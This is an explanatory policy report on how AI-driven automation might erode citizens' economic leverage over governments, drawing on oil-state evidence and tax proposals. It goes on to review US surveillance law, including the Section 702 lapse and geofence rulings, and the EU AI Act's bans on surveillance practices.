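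Weapons may have had similar effects much earlier. Drago and Laine describe research by MacInnes and colleagues on the shift from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many infantry, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

But rulers have often raised large armies without sharing power. Prussia conscripted men throughout the nineteenth century and, from 1849, weighted their votes by how much tax they paid. The Soviet Union mobilised tens of millions of people who had no real vote. New Zealand, on the other hand, gave women the vote in 1893, when it was not at war.

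Taxation has a similarly mixed record. Von Knebel reports that governments that needed money for wars often had to offer political rights in exchange. French kings taxed commoners for 175 years without calling the national assembly, but a financial crisis forced Louis XVI to call it in 1789, and he lost control of it within weeks.

A rival explanation of democracy depends less on people being needed. The political scientist Boix writes that industrialisation helped democracy partly by raising living standards. If prosperity itself makes democracy more stable, AI could strengthen democracy by making countries richer.

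### What oil states show

Rentier states are the closest thing to a test of the argument, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing people's work. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

However, studies that compare oil-rich countries with other countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it discovered oil in 1938, so oil can't be the original reason for its lack of democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) instead used data going back to 1800 to track individual countries as their dependence on oil and minerals changed. They found that greater dependence was not associated with weaker democracy.

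Andersen and Ross replied in *The big oil change* (2014) that this might be true before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. In the 1970s many governments in developing countries took control of their oil industries and began to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies. A 2017 reanalysis by Lall, which used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data, supports Andersen and Ross. Not every reanalysis does, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

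Countries with declining oil production provide another test. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. This is what we would expect if governments that lose their oil money have to rely on their citizens again.

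If Andersen and Ross are right that what matters is whether the government gets the money, the analogy with AI is less straightforward. The companies that earn most from AI are based in a few countries and can move profits to places with low taxes. Many governments could therefore lose the taxes they now collect from workers without gaining much from AI. They would resemble the oil-producing countries of the 1950s, whose oil profits went abroad, more than today's Saudi Arabia.

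Oil money also doesn't determine how a government treats people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. If they are right, surveillance that removed the threat could also remove rulers' reason to share.

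Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and it has remained a democracy. It already had a working democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

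Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when governments' revenues look like those of resource-rich states. But by their own figures, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. The two governments treat their people very differently, so the share of revenue from resources would be a poor warning sign. Norway is also only a partial test of how people fare without leverage, because Norwegians still do the country's work and pay most of its taxes.

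### How much work AI can do

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent.

That is a huge change in 13 months, but it doesn't mean that AI can do 41 per cent of all jobs. The index covers only self-contained projects that people can deliver as computer files. It doesn't cover nursing or plumbing, and it covers little of the work in office jobs that consist largely of finding out what other people want. An agent that fails on almost six projects in ten also needs someone to check its work.

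Employment has changed much less. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell by about 16 per cent among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) misreports this as a 16 per cent rise in unemployment, but some of the young people without these jobs may have found other work or gone back to university. Experienced workers saw no such fall, which fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies will first stop hiring juniors and only later dismiss senior staff, a process they call "pyramid replacement". In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or working hours in 11 exposed occupations. Both studies predate most of the progress on the Remote Labor Index.

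Workers' share of income would be a better measure of their leverage than the number of jobs. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 per cent of the American economy and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. A large and lasting fall would be strong evidence that the economy needed people less.

Such a fall would also change what governments could tax. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of the economy:

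maximum labour tax revenue = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and labour receives 60 per cent of income, the maximum tax revenue from work is 46 per cent of the economy. If labour's share falls to 10 per cent, the maximum is under 10 per cent. The government would then have to get most of its money from something other than people's work.

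Soldiers are harder to replace than office workers. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce governments' need for soldiers but not to eliminate it soon. People still have to supply and repair autonomous weapons.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. Even if AI is better at everything, there is a limit to how much of it anyone can run, so it makes sense to use it where its lead is greatest and leave other work to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a firm produces analyses and letters:

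| | Analyses per hour | Letters per hour | Analyses given up for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI chip | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| One person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The firm has one chip and needs 20 letters an hour. If the chip writes the letters, it has no time for analyses, but if ten people write them, the chip can produce 100 analyses an hour. Each person therefore adds ten analyses an hour to the firm's output, even though nobody could write more than one an hour. If an analysis sells for $2, the firm could pay each person up to $20 an hour.

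Faster AI doesn't necessarily lower that limit. If the chip became ten times faster at both tasks, each person would save a tenth as much of the chip's time, but that time would be worth ten times as much. The limit falls when AI becomes so plentiful that its output is cheap. If an analysis sold for 2 cents, the firm would pay at most 20 cents an hour. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, a hundredfold drop would take less than two years.

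Comparative advantage therefore means that people can still do useful work, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Cheap analyses do little to help someone who needs food and a home, especially if AI companies outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett's guess that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045. The argument from comparative advantage also fails if coordinating people with AI costs more than their work is worth.

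Even decent pay wouldn't guarantee workers leverage. If the ten letter writers went on strike, a firm with one chip would have to switch it to letters and lose all its analyses, while a firm with 1,000 chips would switch one and lose only 0.1 per cent of them. A general strike could therefore make little difference even in a country with full employment.

### Votes, property and goodwill

Governments already serve many people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners rarely work and never fight, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Young men in the United States kept the vote after conscription ended in 1973. Rights won when rulers needed people can therefore outlast that need. But pensioners have children who work and pay taxes, and the young men were still workers. No country has tested whether democracy would survive if almost nobody had economic leverage.

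Recent history gives some reason for confidence. *Why Democracies Survive*, using evidence from 1920 to 2019, finds that wealth and competition between parties have made democracies more durable than they look, and that most backsliding did not end in breakdown. The political scientist Daniel Treisman estimates in *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) that the risk of breakdown in the United States is extremely low. Von Knebel cites a less encouraging study in which only a fifth of democracies that had begun to turn autocratic avoided breakdown. The studies define decline differently, but all of them cover a period when rich countries needed their workers, so they can't show how much of democracy's strength came from wealth and how much from that need.

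Property can protect people too. Someone with shares in AI companies would gain from automation even after losing a job. But most people own few shares, and their value depends on a government that enforces the owners' rights. Kulveit and colleagues also mention the English aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Altruism might go further than the pessimists expect, because AI could make generosity cheap. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy. If output grew tenfold, the same amount of spending would take only 7 per cent of it. Rulers who cared only slightly about everyone else might be willing to pay that. Drago and Laine reply that competition has no natural stopping point, so rulers locked in an arms race might feel unable to spare even 7 per cent. The support would also depend on the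 next ruler being as generous.

Rivalry among the powerful has sometimes helped ordinary people. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Rival leaders still have a reason to court the public where elections decide who governs. If power is settled by force instead, they have little reason to seek the support of people who can offer neither soldiers nor labour.

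Citizens can use AI themselves to organise, investigate officials or challenge decisions they could not have afforded to fight before. That would help most in a country with independent courts. In Dragu and Lupu's model, technology that helps activists organise also leads the government to repress them more. Von Knebel considers whether cheap autonomous weapons could make rulers afraid of their citizens again, but terrorists could get the same weapons.

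### What surveillance adds

Surveillance matters most to this argument when people have lost their economic leverage and have no effective vote. A ruler may then have little reason to provide schools or hospitals but still fear mass protest. The best evidence that surveillance can replace welfare as a way to prevent unrest is Xu's finding that Chinese counties cut welfare after introducing police databases. The government still needed workers at the time, so surveillance can weaken people's position even without automation.

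It is less clear how much rulers have conceded out of fear of revolt. Earl Grey, who led Britain's electoral reform of 1832, said he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. But von Knebel finds little correlation across countries between democracy and an armed population, and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy. If he is right, losing the ability to revolt would matter less than Garfinkel suggests.

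Peaceful resistance may be a bigger loss. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns to remove governments or win independence between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns often work by persuading workers, officials and soldiers to stop cooperating. Surveillance makes such refusals harder to organise, and automation makes them less damaging to the government.

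### Keeping people necessary

Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, such as tools that leave decisions to a person who knows the local situation. They also want to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They admit that this won't keep people competitive forever, but think it would give people time to acquire wealth and strengthen institutions.

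There may be less time than they hoped. In April 2025 they relied partly on a trend implying that AI would not do month-long software tasks reliably for almost seven years. The rise in the Remote Labor Index, which measures something different, suggests faster progress. Employers also have little reason to choose a tool that needs a worker if a cheaper system doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it.

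Another option is to reserve jobs that involve force for people, so that soldiers, police officers and prison guards can still refuse orders. Amodei's worry about enforcers suggests why this might matter. The number of people would matter as much as their presence. A law could require a human to approve every drone attack and still let one loyal officer command a thousand drones, whereas a thousand soldiers would each have to decide whether to fire. Reserving these jobs for people would be expensive, and a government that feared a more automated enemy would be tempted to stop doing it. The restriction might be easier to keep for domestic policing, since police don't have to compete with a foreign army.

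### Income without leverage

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, charged as a percentage of the price of using AI models. Only final consumers would pay it, and governments would collect it where people use the AI, so poorer countries that host no AI companies could benefit. Cloud computing companies would check how many tokens had been used. If that failed, the fallback would be average rates or a closer inspection. Models that people run on their own machines would be much harder to tax.

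The tax might not raise much. Google's models were processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. If those tokens sold for 10 cents per million, a 10 per cent tax on them would raise about $380 million a year, less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of American federal revenue. At fifty times that price, it would raise about $19 billion, still under half a per cent. Token use is growing quickly, but prices are falling quickly too.

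Irwin and colleagues present the tax partly as a remedy for citizens' loss of influence, but it could make that loss worse. A government funded by token taxes would depend even less on people's work, much like a rentier state. It would still need people to have money to spend, because the tax falls on consumers. But if that money came from the government, the tax would only recover part of what the government had paid out.

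Basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has a similar weakness. It could prevent poverty and would give workers some leverage over employers while employers still needed them, because people with another income can refuse a bad job. But it would not give recipients leverage over the government that paid it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the government would gain leverage over recipients. Surveillance could make this dangerous, because a government that could identify everyone at a march could also stop their payments the same evening.

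Alaska shows that people need votes to protect a payment like this. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Two years later, a candidate who promised to restore the full dividend won the governorship. Receiving the dividend would not, by itself, have let Alaskans put pressure on the government.

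Broad ownership of capital could give people more leverage, depending on what owners can do with it. A share in a national fund is much like basic income if officials manage the fund and can change the rules. Shares that people own directly and can vote with are harder to take away. Drago and Laine also hope that people will eventually own the chips that run their AI. If citizens controlled a large part of a country's computing power, they could withhold it, as workers can now withhold their labour. But a government can seize a data centre more easily than it can make millions of people work well. Computers in people's homes would be harder to seize but more expensive to run.

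All these arrangements depend on institutions that can stop a government from cancelling them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes and AI delegates that advocate for people's interests, but warn that more direct democracy could leave the state open to manipulation through culture. Norway's experience suggests that timing also matters, since its voters, courts and press were already strong when the oil money arrived. A government that has stopped needing its citizens will have little reason to strengthen such checks on its power.

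## American limits on government surveillance

The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, is the main constitutional limit on American government surveillance. It forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Police who want to search for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant from a judge. The judge must find probable cause (a fair probability that the search will produce evidence) and define what the police may search. The amendment restrains only the government and those acting for it, so an app developer can track its users without a warrant. It also applies only to what counts as a "search", and much of the legal argument about new technology is about what that word covers.

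### From phone booths to phone locations

Courts once decided whether the government had conducted a search mainly by asking whether it had trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth. They never entered the booth, but the Supreme Court called this a search because the caller could reasonably expect privacy. Courts have since asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

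In the 1970s the Court created a large exception, the third-party doctrine, which holds that people who voluntarily give information to someone else can no longer expect to keep it from the government. *United States v. Miller* (1976) applied this to cheques and deposit slips held by a bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied it to the numbers a person dials. Now that nearly everything people do on a phone passes through some company, the same doctrine could expose most of their lives to the government.

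*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained records of the cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to, which gave his rough location about 101 times a day. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records reveal almost everywhere a person goes, exist for everyone and not only for suspects, and let police look into the past. It added that people don't really choose to share them, since it is hard to live without a phone. The Court left open whether police could get less than seven days of records without a warrant.

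The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. The case concerned a man who stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they got a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to find phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the theft. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location feature. The Court rejected both arguments because even a short record can show who visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally, and because people do not give up their privacy by using the ordinary functions of a phone.

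Five justices joined this reasoning and three dissented. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the location records as Chatrie's property. He asked why tracking a man digitally for an hour invades his privacy when an officer can tail him for an hour without a warrant. The majority's best answer is that an officer must decide in advance whom to follow, while Google had already recorded the movements of everyone in its database. In effect, the Court gave some constitutional protection to the privacy people have when information about them is hard to gather.

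The ruling may have little effect on Chatrie or Google. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie will lose anyway, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location records onto users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants as a result. Other apps still collect location records, and police will now normally need a warrant to demand them.

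### Buying instead of demanding

Agencies can often avoid that requirement by buying similar records from a data broker. They take the view that *Carpenter* limits their power to force a company to hand over records but does not stop them from buying them. Immigration agencies and the military have bought phone location data this way. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance laws, writes in Just Security that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day. Some of these records included browsing history or the contents of communications.

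Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that *Chatrie* does not address government purchases of location data. The Court's concern about a government that can look up anyone's past movements applies however the government gets the data. Defenders of the purchases could argue that it would be odd to bar only the American government from buying data that advertisers and foreign spies can buy, though advertisers, unlike the government, cannot arrest people. The majority also described police who "demand" information from a company, which is different from buying it from a willing seller. Gorsuch's property approach might not do much to limit these purchases either, if users have agreed to terms that let an app sell their data.

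For now, agencies mostly set their own limits. A 2024 policy framework for the intelligence agencies provides for extra protection of "sensitive" commercially available information, but does not specify that location data is sensitive. Each agency decides what counts as sensitive, partly by judging whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans.

### Recording every public conversation

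Amodei has raised the possibility that a government could record every conversation in public places and use AI to transcribe and search them. Current law would probably stop part of this. Someone addressing a rally cannot expect privacy, and an officer in the crowd may take notes. But in *Katz*, the Court protected the words of a caller in a glass phone booth on a public street. Two friends talking quietly on a park bench with nobody nearby would have a good claim that a hidden microphone invaded their privacy. The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 also generally forbids officials and private companies to record conversations that the speakers reasonably expect nobody to intercept, unless a speaker consents or a court approves.

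It is probably lawful to record a conversation that any passer-by could overhear, but it may not be lawful to record all such conversations. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court allowed police to use a radio beeper to follow a car on public roads, but said that different principles might apply to much more sweeping surveillance. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled on a case closer to Amodei's example. Baltimore had hired planes to photograph most of the city for up to 12 hours a day, so that police could trace people's movements to and from crimes. The judges held by eight votes to seven that this was a search, even though the planes photographed only what people did outdoors.

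The full scheme might well fail in court, though the decision could be close, as the Baltimore vote was. A government could get much of the same information with less legal risk by using cameras without microphones, number plate readers and a model that reads public posts. No Supreme Court decision clearly limits what an agency may infer by combining records it obtained lawfully.

### Foreign intelligence

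Different rules govern foreign intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies target foreigners outside the United States and require American companies to hand over the targets' calls, emails and other messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' communications it collects this way.

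FBI agents can search this collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant. They made 2,964,643 such searches in 2021, according to The Record, though a large share were meant to find potential victims of foreign hackers. The surveillance court found that the FBI's violations of the search rules were "persistent and widespread". Agents had looked up people arrested at protests, political donors and a member of the House Intelligence Committee.

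Stricter procedures cut the number of searches to 119,383 in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024. A 2024 law wrote some of these procedures into statute. It also barred the FBI, with limited exceptions, from searching the data solely to find evidence of a crime, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. In 2025 the number of searches rose by about a third, to 7,413.

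Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is broader. It allows agencies to collect communications abroad in bulk, without choosing a target, and no court supervises them. The NSA recorded phone calls in the Bahamas under this order. The CIA's bulk collection has also included Americans' financial records. In a second article for Just Security, Patel says agencies almost certainly collect far more under the order than under Section 702, though most of the evidence is secret.

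The government does not regard either programme as mass domestic surveillance, because neither targets Americans. It has not always kept foreign and domestic surveillance separate. During the Vietnam War, an Army intelligence programme used about 1,500 agents to monitor groups including civil rights organisations and anti-war demonstrators, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

### Old rules and language models

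Minimisation rules limit how long an agency keeps Americans' data, who sees it and how analysts search it. Patel argues that language models weaken all three protections.

Her first concern is retention. Agencies are generally supposed to delete information about Americans after five years if nobody has found a use for it. They can keep it longer if a senior official states in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence purpose. Writing these justifications used to take analysts' time, but if a model could write 10,000 a day, an official who spent eight hours approving them would have less than three seconds for each. Analysts might also mark more material as useful in the hope that a model will later find a connection they missed.

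Masking hides Americans' identities in intelligence reports behind labels such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which records the request and its decision. A model might work out the name from details in several reports, so the analyst wouldn't need to make a request that the agency could review and record. The experiments on redacted interviews with scientists suggest that this is possible. Intelligence reports may contain fewer clues, but an agency has far more data to compare them with.

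The rules on querying apply when an analyst types a term that identifies an American, such as a name or email address. The system records the term, so an auditor can later ask why the analyst used it. But if the analyst asks a model who is organising a protest, as in Patel's example, the answer may name an American the analyst had never heard of. Nobody typed that person's name, so the restriction on searching for Americans may not apply. An AI agent could also write and refine its own searches, which would make the record harder to follow.

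Patel's argument is about what models could do, not known abuses. The government has not said how much it uses them on this data, and any surveillance court ruling on the subject remains classified. Software could also make the rules easier to enforce. An agency could record every question and message that a model reads, and have the model hide Americans' names. The querying problem is harder to solve. Congress could require approval whenever a system retrieves an American's message, whatever the analyst typed, but an email address often doesn't reveal its owner's nationality.

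The White House has set its own rules on AI in national security, but a president can withdraw them without asking Congress. President Biden's 2024 memorandum and framework required agencies to assess the risks of some AI systems, and barred them from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. Patel thought the rules gave agencies too much discretion. President Trump rescinded them on 5 June 2026 and replaced them with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the use of AI to be consistent with civil liberties and privacy law but gives no details. The administration planned to issue a framework of safeguards in September 2026.

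### The lapse of Section 702

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. It had passed two short extensions in the spring, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, but a third failed in the House the day before the deadline. Lawmakers disagreed about reform, and some also objected to a nomination for an intelligence post.

Collection continued anyway, because in March the surveillance court had reportedly approved the programme for another year, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that the current orders will expire on 17 March 2027. Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned in News From The States that companies might go to court and interrupt the collection. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) notes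 that the government can still ask the surveillance court to enforce its demands, and that the court upheld this power in 2008 after an earlier law expired.

Once the court's approval expires, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would exclude many foreigners who merely have useful information. In June, Grassley and Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could leave the surveillance with less judicial oversight than under Section 702, although it probably could not by itself compel American companies to cooperate.

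In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that some Democrats who support the programme also had a reason to hurry. Their party had just won the midterm elections, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, describes privacy advocates' anger at Himes and Senator Mark Warner for trying to renew the law before then.

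More than 25 civil society groups signed a letter opposing the use of the defence bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that helped organise the letter, argues in *EFF to Congress* (Guariglia, 2026) that mass surveillance is too important an issue to put into a must-pass bill. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and anoni.net still treated it as open on 4 December.

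### Should the FBI need a warrant?

The longest-running dispute is whether agents should need a warrant to search the Section 702 collection for Americans' communications. Supporters of a warrant requirement say the FBI should not be able to read an American's private messages without a judge's approval just because the other person in the conversation is a foreign target. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for one defendant's communications without a warrant, but she still allowed the evidence.

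Intelligence officials reply that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, and that waiting for a warrant could be dangerous. Early in an investigation, agents often lack probable cause because they are still trying to learn whether an American is a spy, a victim or an innocent contact. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, classifies 786 of the FBI's searches in 2025 as being about victims. A law could let agents search with a victim's consent, but they may need the search to find out who the victim is.

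The objection that a warrant requirement would create too much paperwork is weaker than it used to be. Only about 28 per cent of the FBI's searches in 2025 returned any information. If agents could check for a match freely and needed a warrant only to read the results, the FBI would have had to file at most about 2,100 applications that year, or eight per working day. Applications from the NSA and CIA would add to that total. The fact sheet also lists the FBI's rate of compliance with its search rules as 98.9 per cent. This is a great improvement, but the rate measures only whether agents followed the existing rules, which do not require a judge's approval.

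The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, according to Michigan Public. This suggests the collection is useful, but it does not show how much would be lost if agents needed a warrant to search it for information about Americans. Such searches are a small part of the programme.

Official reviews have similarly distinguished bulk from targeted surveillance. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It judged Section 702, which starts with chosen targets, much more valuable and credited it with helping to uncover terrorist plots. In 2023 the board again called the Section 702 programme valuable, but a three-to-two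 majority said the government had offered little justification for the FBI's searches for information about Americans and recommended requiring court approval for them. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board opposed a warrant requirement that year. In January 2025 President Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

A warrant rule would also need careful wording to cover AI. If it applied only when an agent typed an American's name, agents could avoid it by using a model that searches by meaning. The rule would not protect foreigners, whom the agencies could still target and search for without a warrant.

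### Other proposals in Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close much of the data-purchase gap by stopping federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would need a warrant to demand. Companies could still sell the same data to one another. The bill passed the House in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, still before Congress, goes further by combining limits on data purchases with changes to foreign intelligence surveillance. Its 2023 version would have required a warrant to search for Americans' communications.

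Neither approach deals with data that the government already holds for other purposes, such as health or tax records. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share such records and generally forbids them to keep records of how people exercise their right to free speech, but it has broad exceptions, including for law enforcement. Many of its protections apply only to records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier, so a model that searches by meaning could create the same difficulty here as under Section 702. *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) calls for the act to cover more and for independent oversight of how agencies follow it.

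Patel wants Congress to make agencies disclose how their AI models are trained, how well they perform and how they affect Americans. Agencies would also have to show that the rules on retention, masking and querying still work when analysts use the models. Disclosure alone would not forbid any kind of surveillance, and agencies would probably classify many of the details. But they could test the rules without revealing their sources. For example, an inspector could give a model reports about fictional Americans with the names masked, and count how many names it recovered.

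## Bans on particular uses in Europe and elsewhere

The bill to stop American agencies from buying phone locations would limit what the government can collect. A law can also forbid a particular use of data without limiting its collection. If a city bans its police from running face recognition on street footage, the cameras can keep recording and officers can still watch the footage.

Banning a particular use can protect people whose data the state already holds, while letting the police keep footage for purposes few people object to, such as investigating a stabbing. But an agency can break such a ban on its own computers, where outsiders are unlikely to notice, and the data is still there if a later government repeals the ban. Limiting collection leaves less data to misuse, but the police will sometimes lack a recording they need.

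### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Article 5 bans some practices, and six of these bans concern surveillance. Several cover only biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or physical behaviour, such as their faces, voices or gait.

| Practice | What the Act forbids | What it still allows |
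|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Scoring people on their behaviour or character over time, if this leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | A credit score based on relevant financial records |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Helping a human assess someone whom objective facts already link to a crime |
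| Scraping | Building a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV | Collecting pictures of particular people |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Biometric categorisation | Using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality | Some sorting of biometric data by the police |
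| Real-time remote biometric identification | Police use in public places, such as live face recognition | Three exceptions, with prior approval |

The scraping ban limits collection rather than use, and is aimed at companies like Clearview AI, an American firm that gathered billions of images of faces from the internet. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 under older privacy law, but the company has no office in the EU and called the fine unenforceable.

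The ban on crime prediction is limited by the word "solely", so police can still use a model that considers a man's personality if they also have other evidence, such as a witness who saw him near the burgled house. It also covers only predictions of crime, so it would not stop police from using a model to list people likely to attend a lawful march.

The ban on biometric categorisation does not cover inferring people's politics from what they write. Software that guessed people's party from their faces would be illegal, but the models in Lee and colleagues' experiments used Reddit comments. Similarly, an employer may not use AI to detect anger in a worker's voice, but this ban does not stop it from using a language model to look for anger in the wording of the worker's emails. Other EU law gives some protection by treating political opinions as sensitive data and allowing the police to process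 them only when strictly necessary.

### Live face recognition and its exceptions

Police in the EU may use live face recognition to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine terrorist threat. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

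The country must first pass a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each search. In an emergency the police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. Much of the London police's use of camera vans would probably be illegal under these rules, because they also look for people wanted for lesser offences.

The Act treats searches of recorded video much more leniently. Police who may not scan a march live could film it and search the footage that evening, if they are investigating a specific crime. The distinction mattered in Hungary, where parliament voted in March 2025 to let the police use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings. The police then banned that year's Budapest Pride march, and attending carried a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The Act does not allow live searches for such a minor offence, so the plan's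 legality depended partly on whether the Hungarian system counted as "real-time". Huge crowds marched anyway, and the police later said they would not fine them.

Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advised Britain against copying the Act, calling its safeguards vague at best and easy to get round at worst. This criticism seems fair for later searches but too harsh for live ones, because the need for a national law and outside approval is a real obstacle to them.

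### Enforcement, delay and national security

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and regulators could enforce them from 2 August that year. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, so the police may face no such penalty. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no regulator had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect, and enforcement was split among many authorities.

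In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which kept the existing bans and added two, on sexual images of people who have not consented and on child sexual abuse material. But it postponed the duties that apply to many "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They include a rule that police who search recorded video for a particular suspect must ask for approval beforehand or within 48 hours. Data protection law applies in the meantime, but it is less specific.

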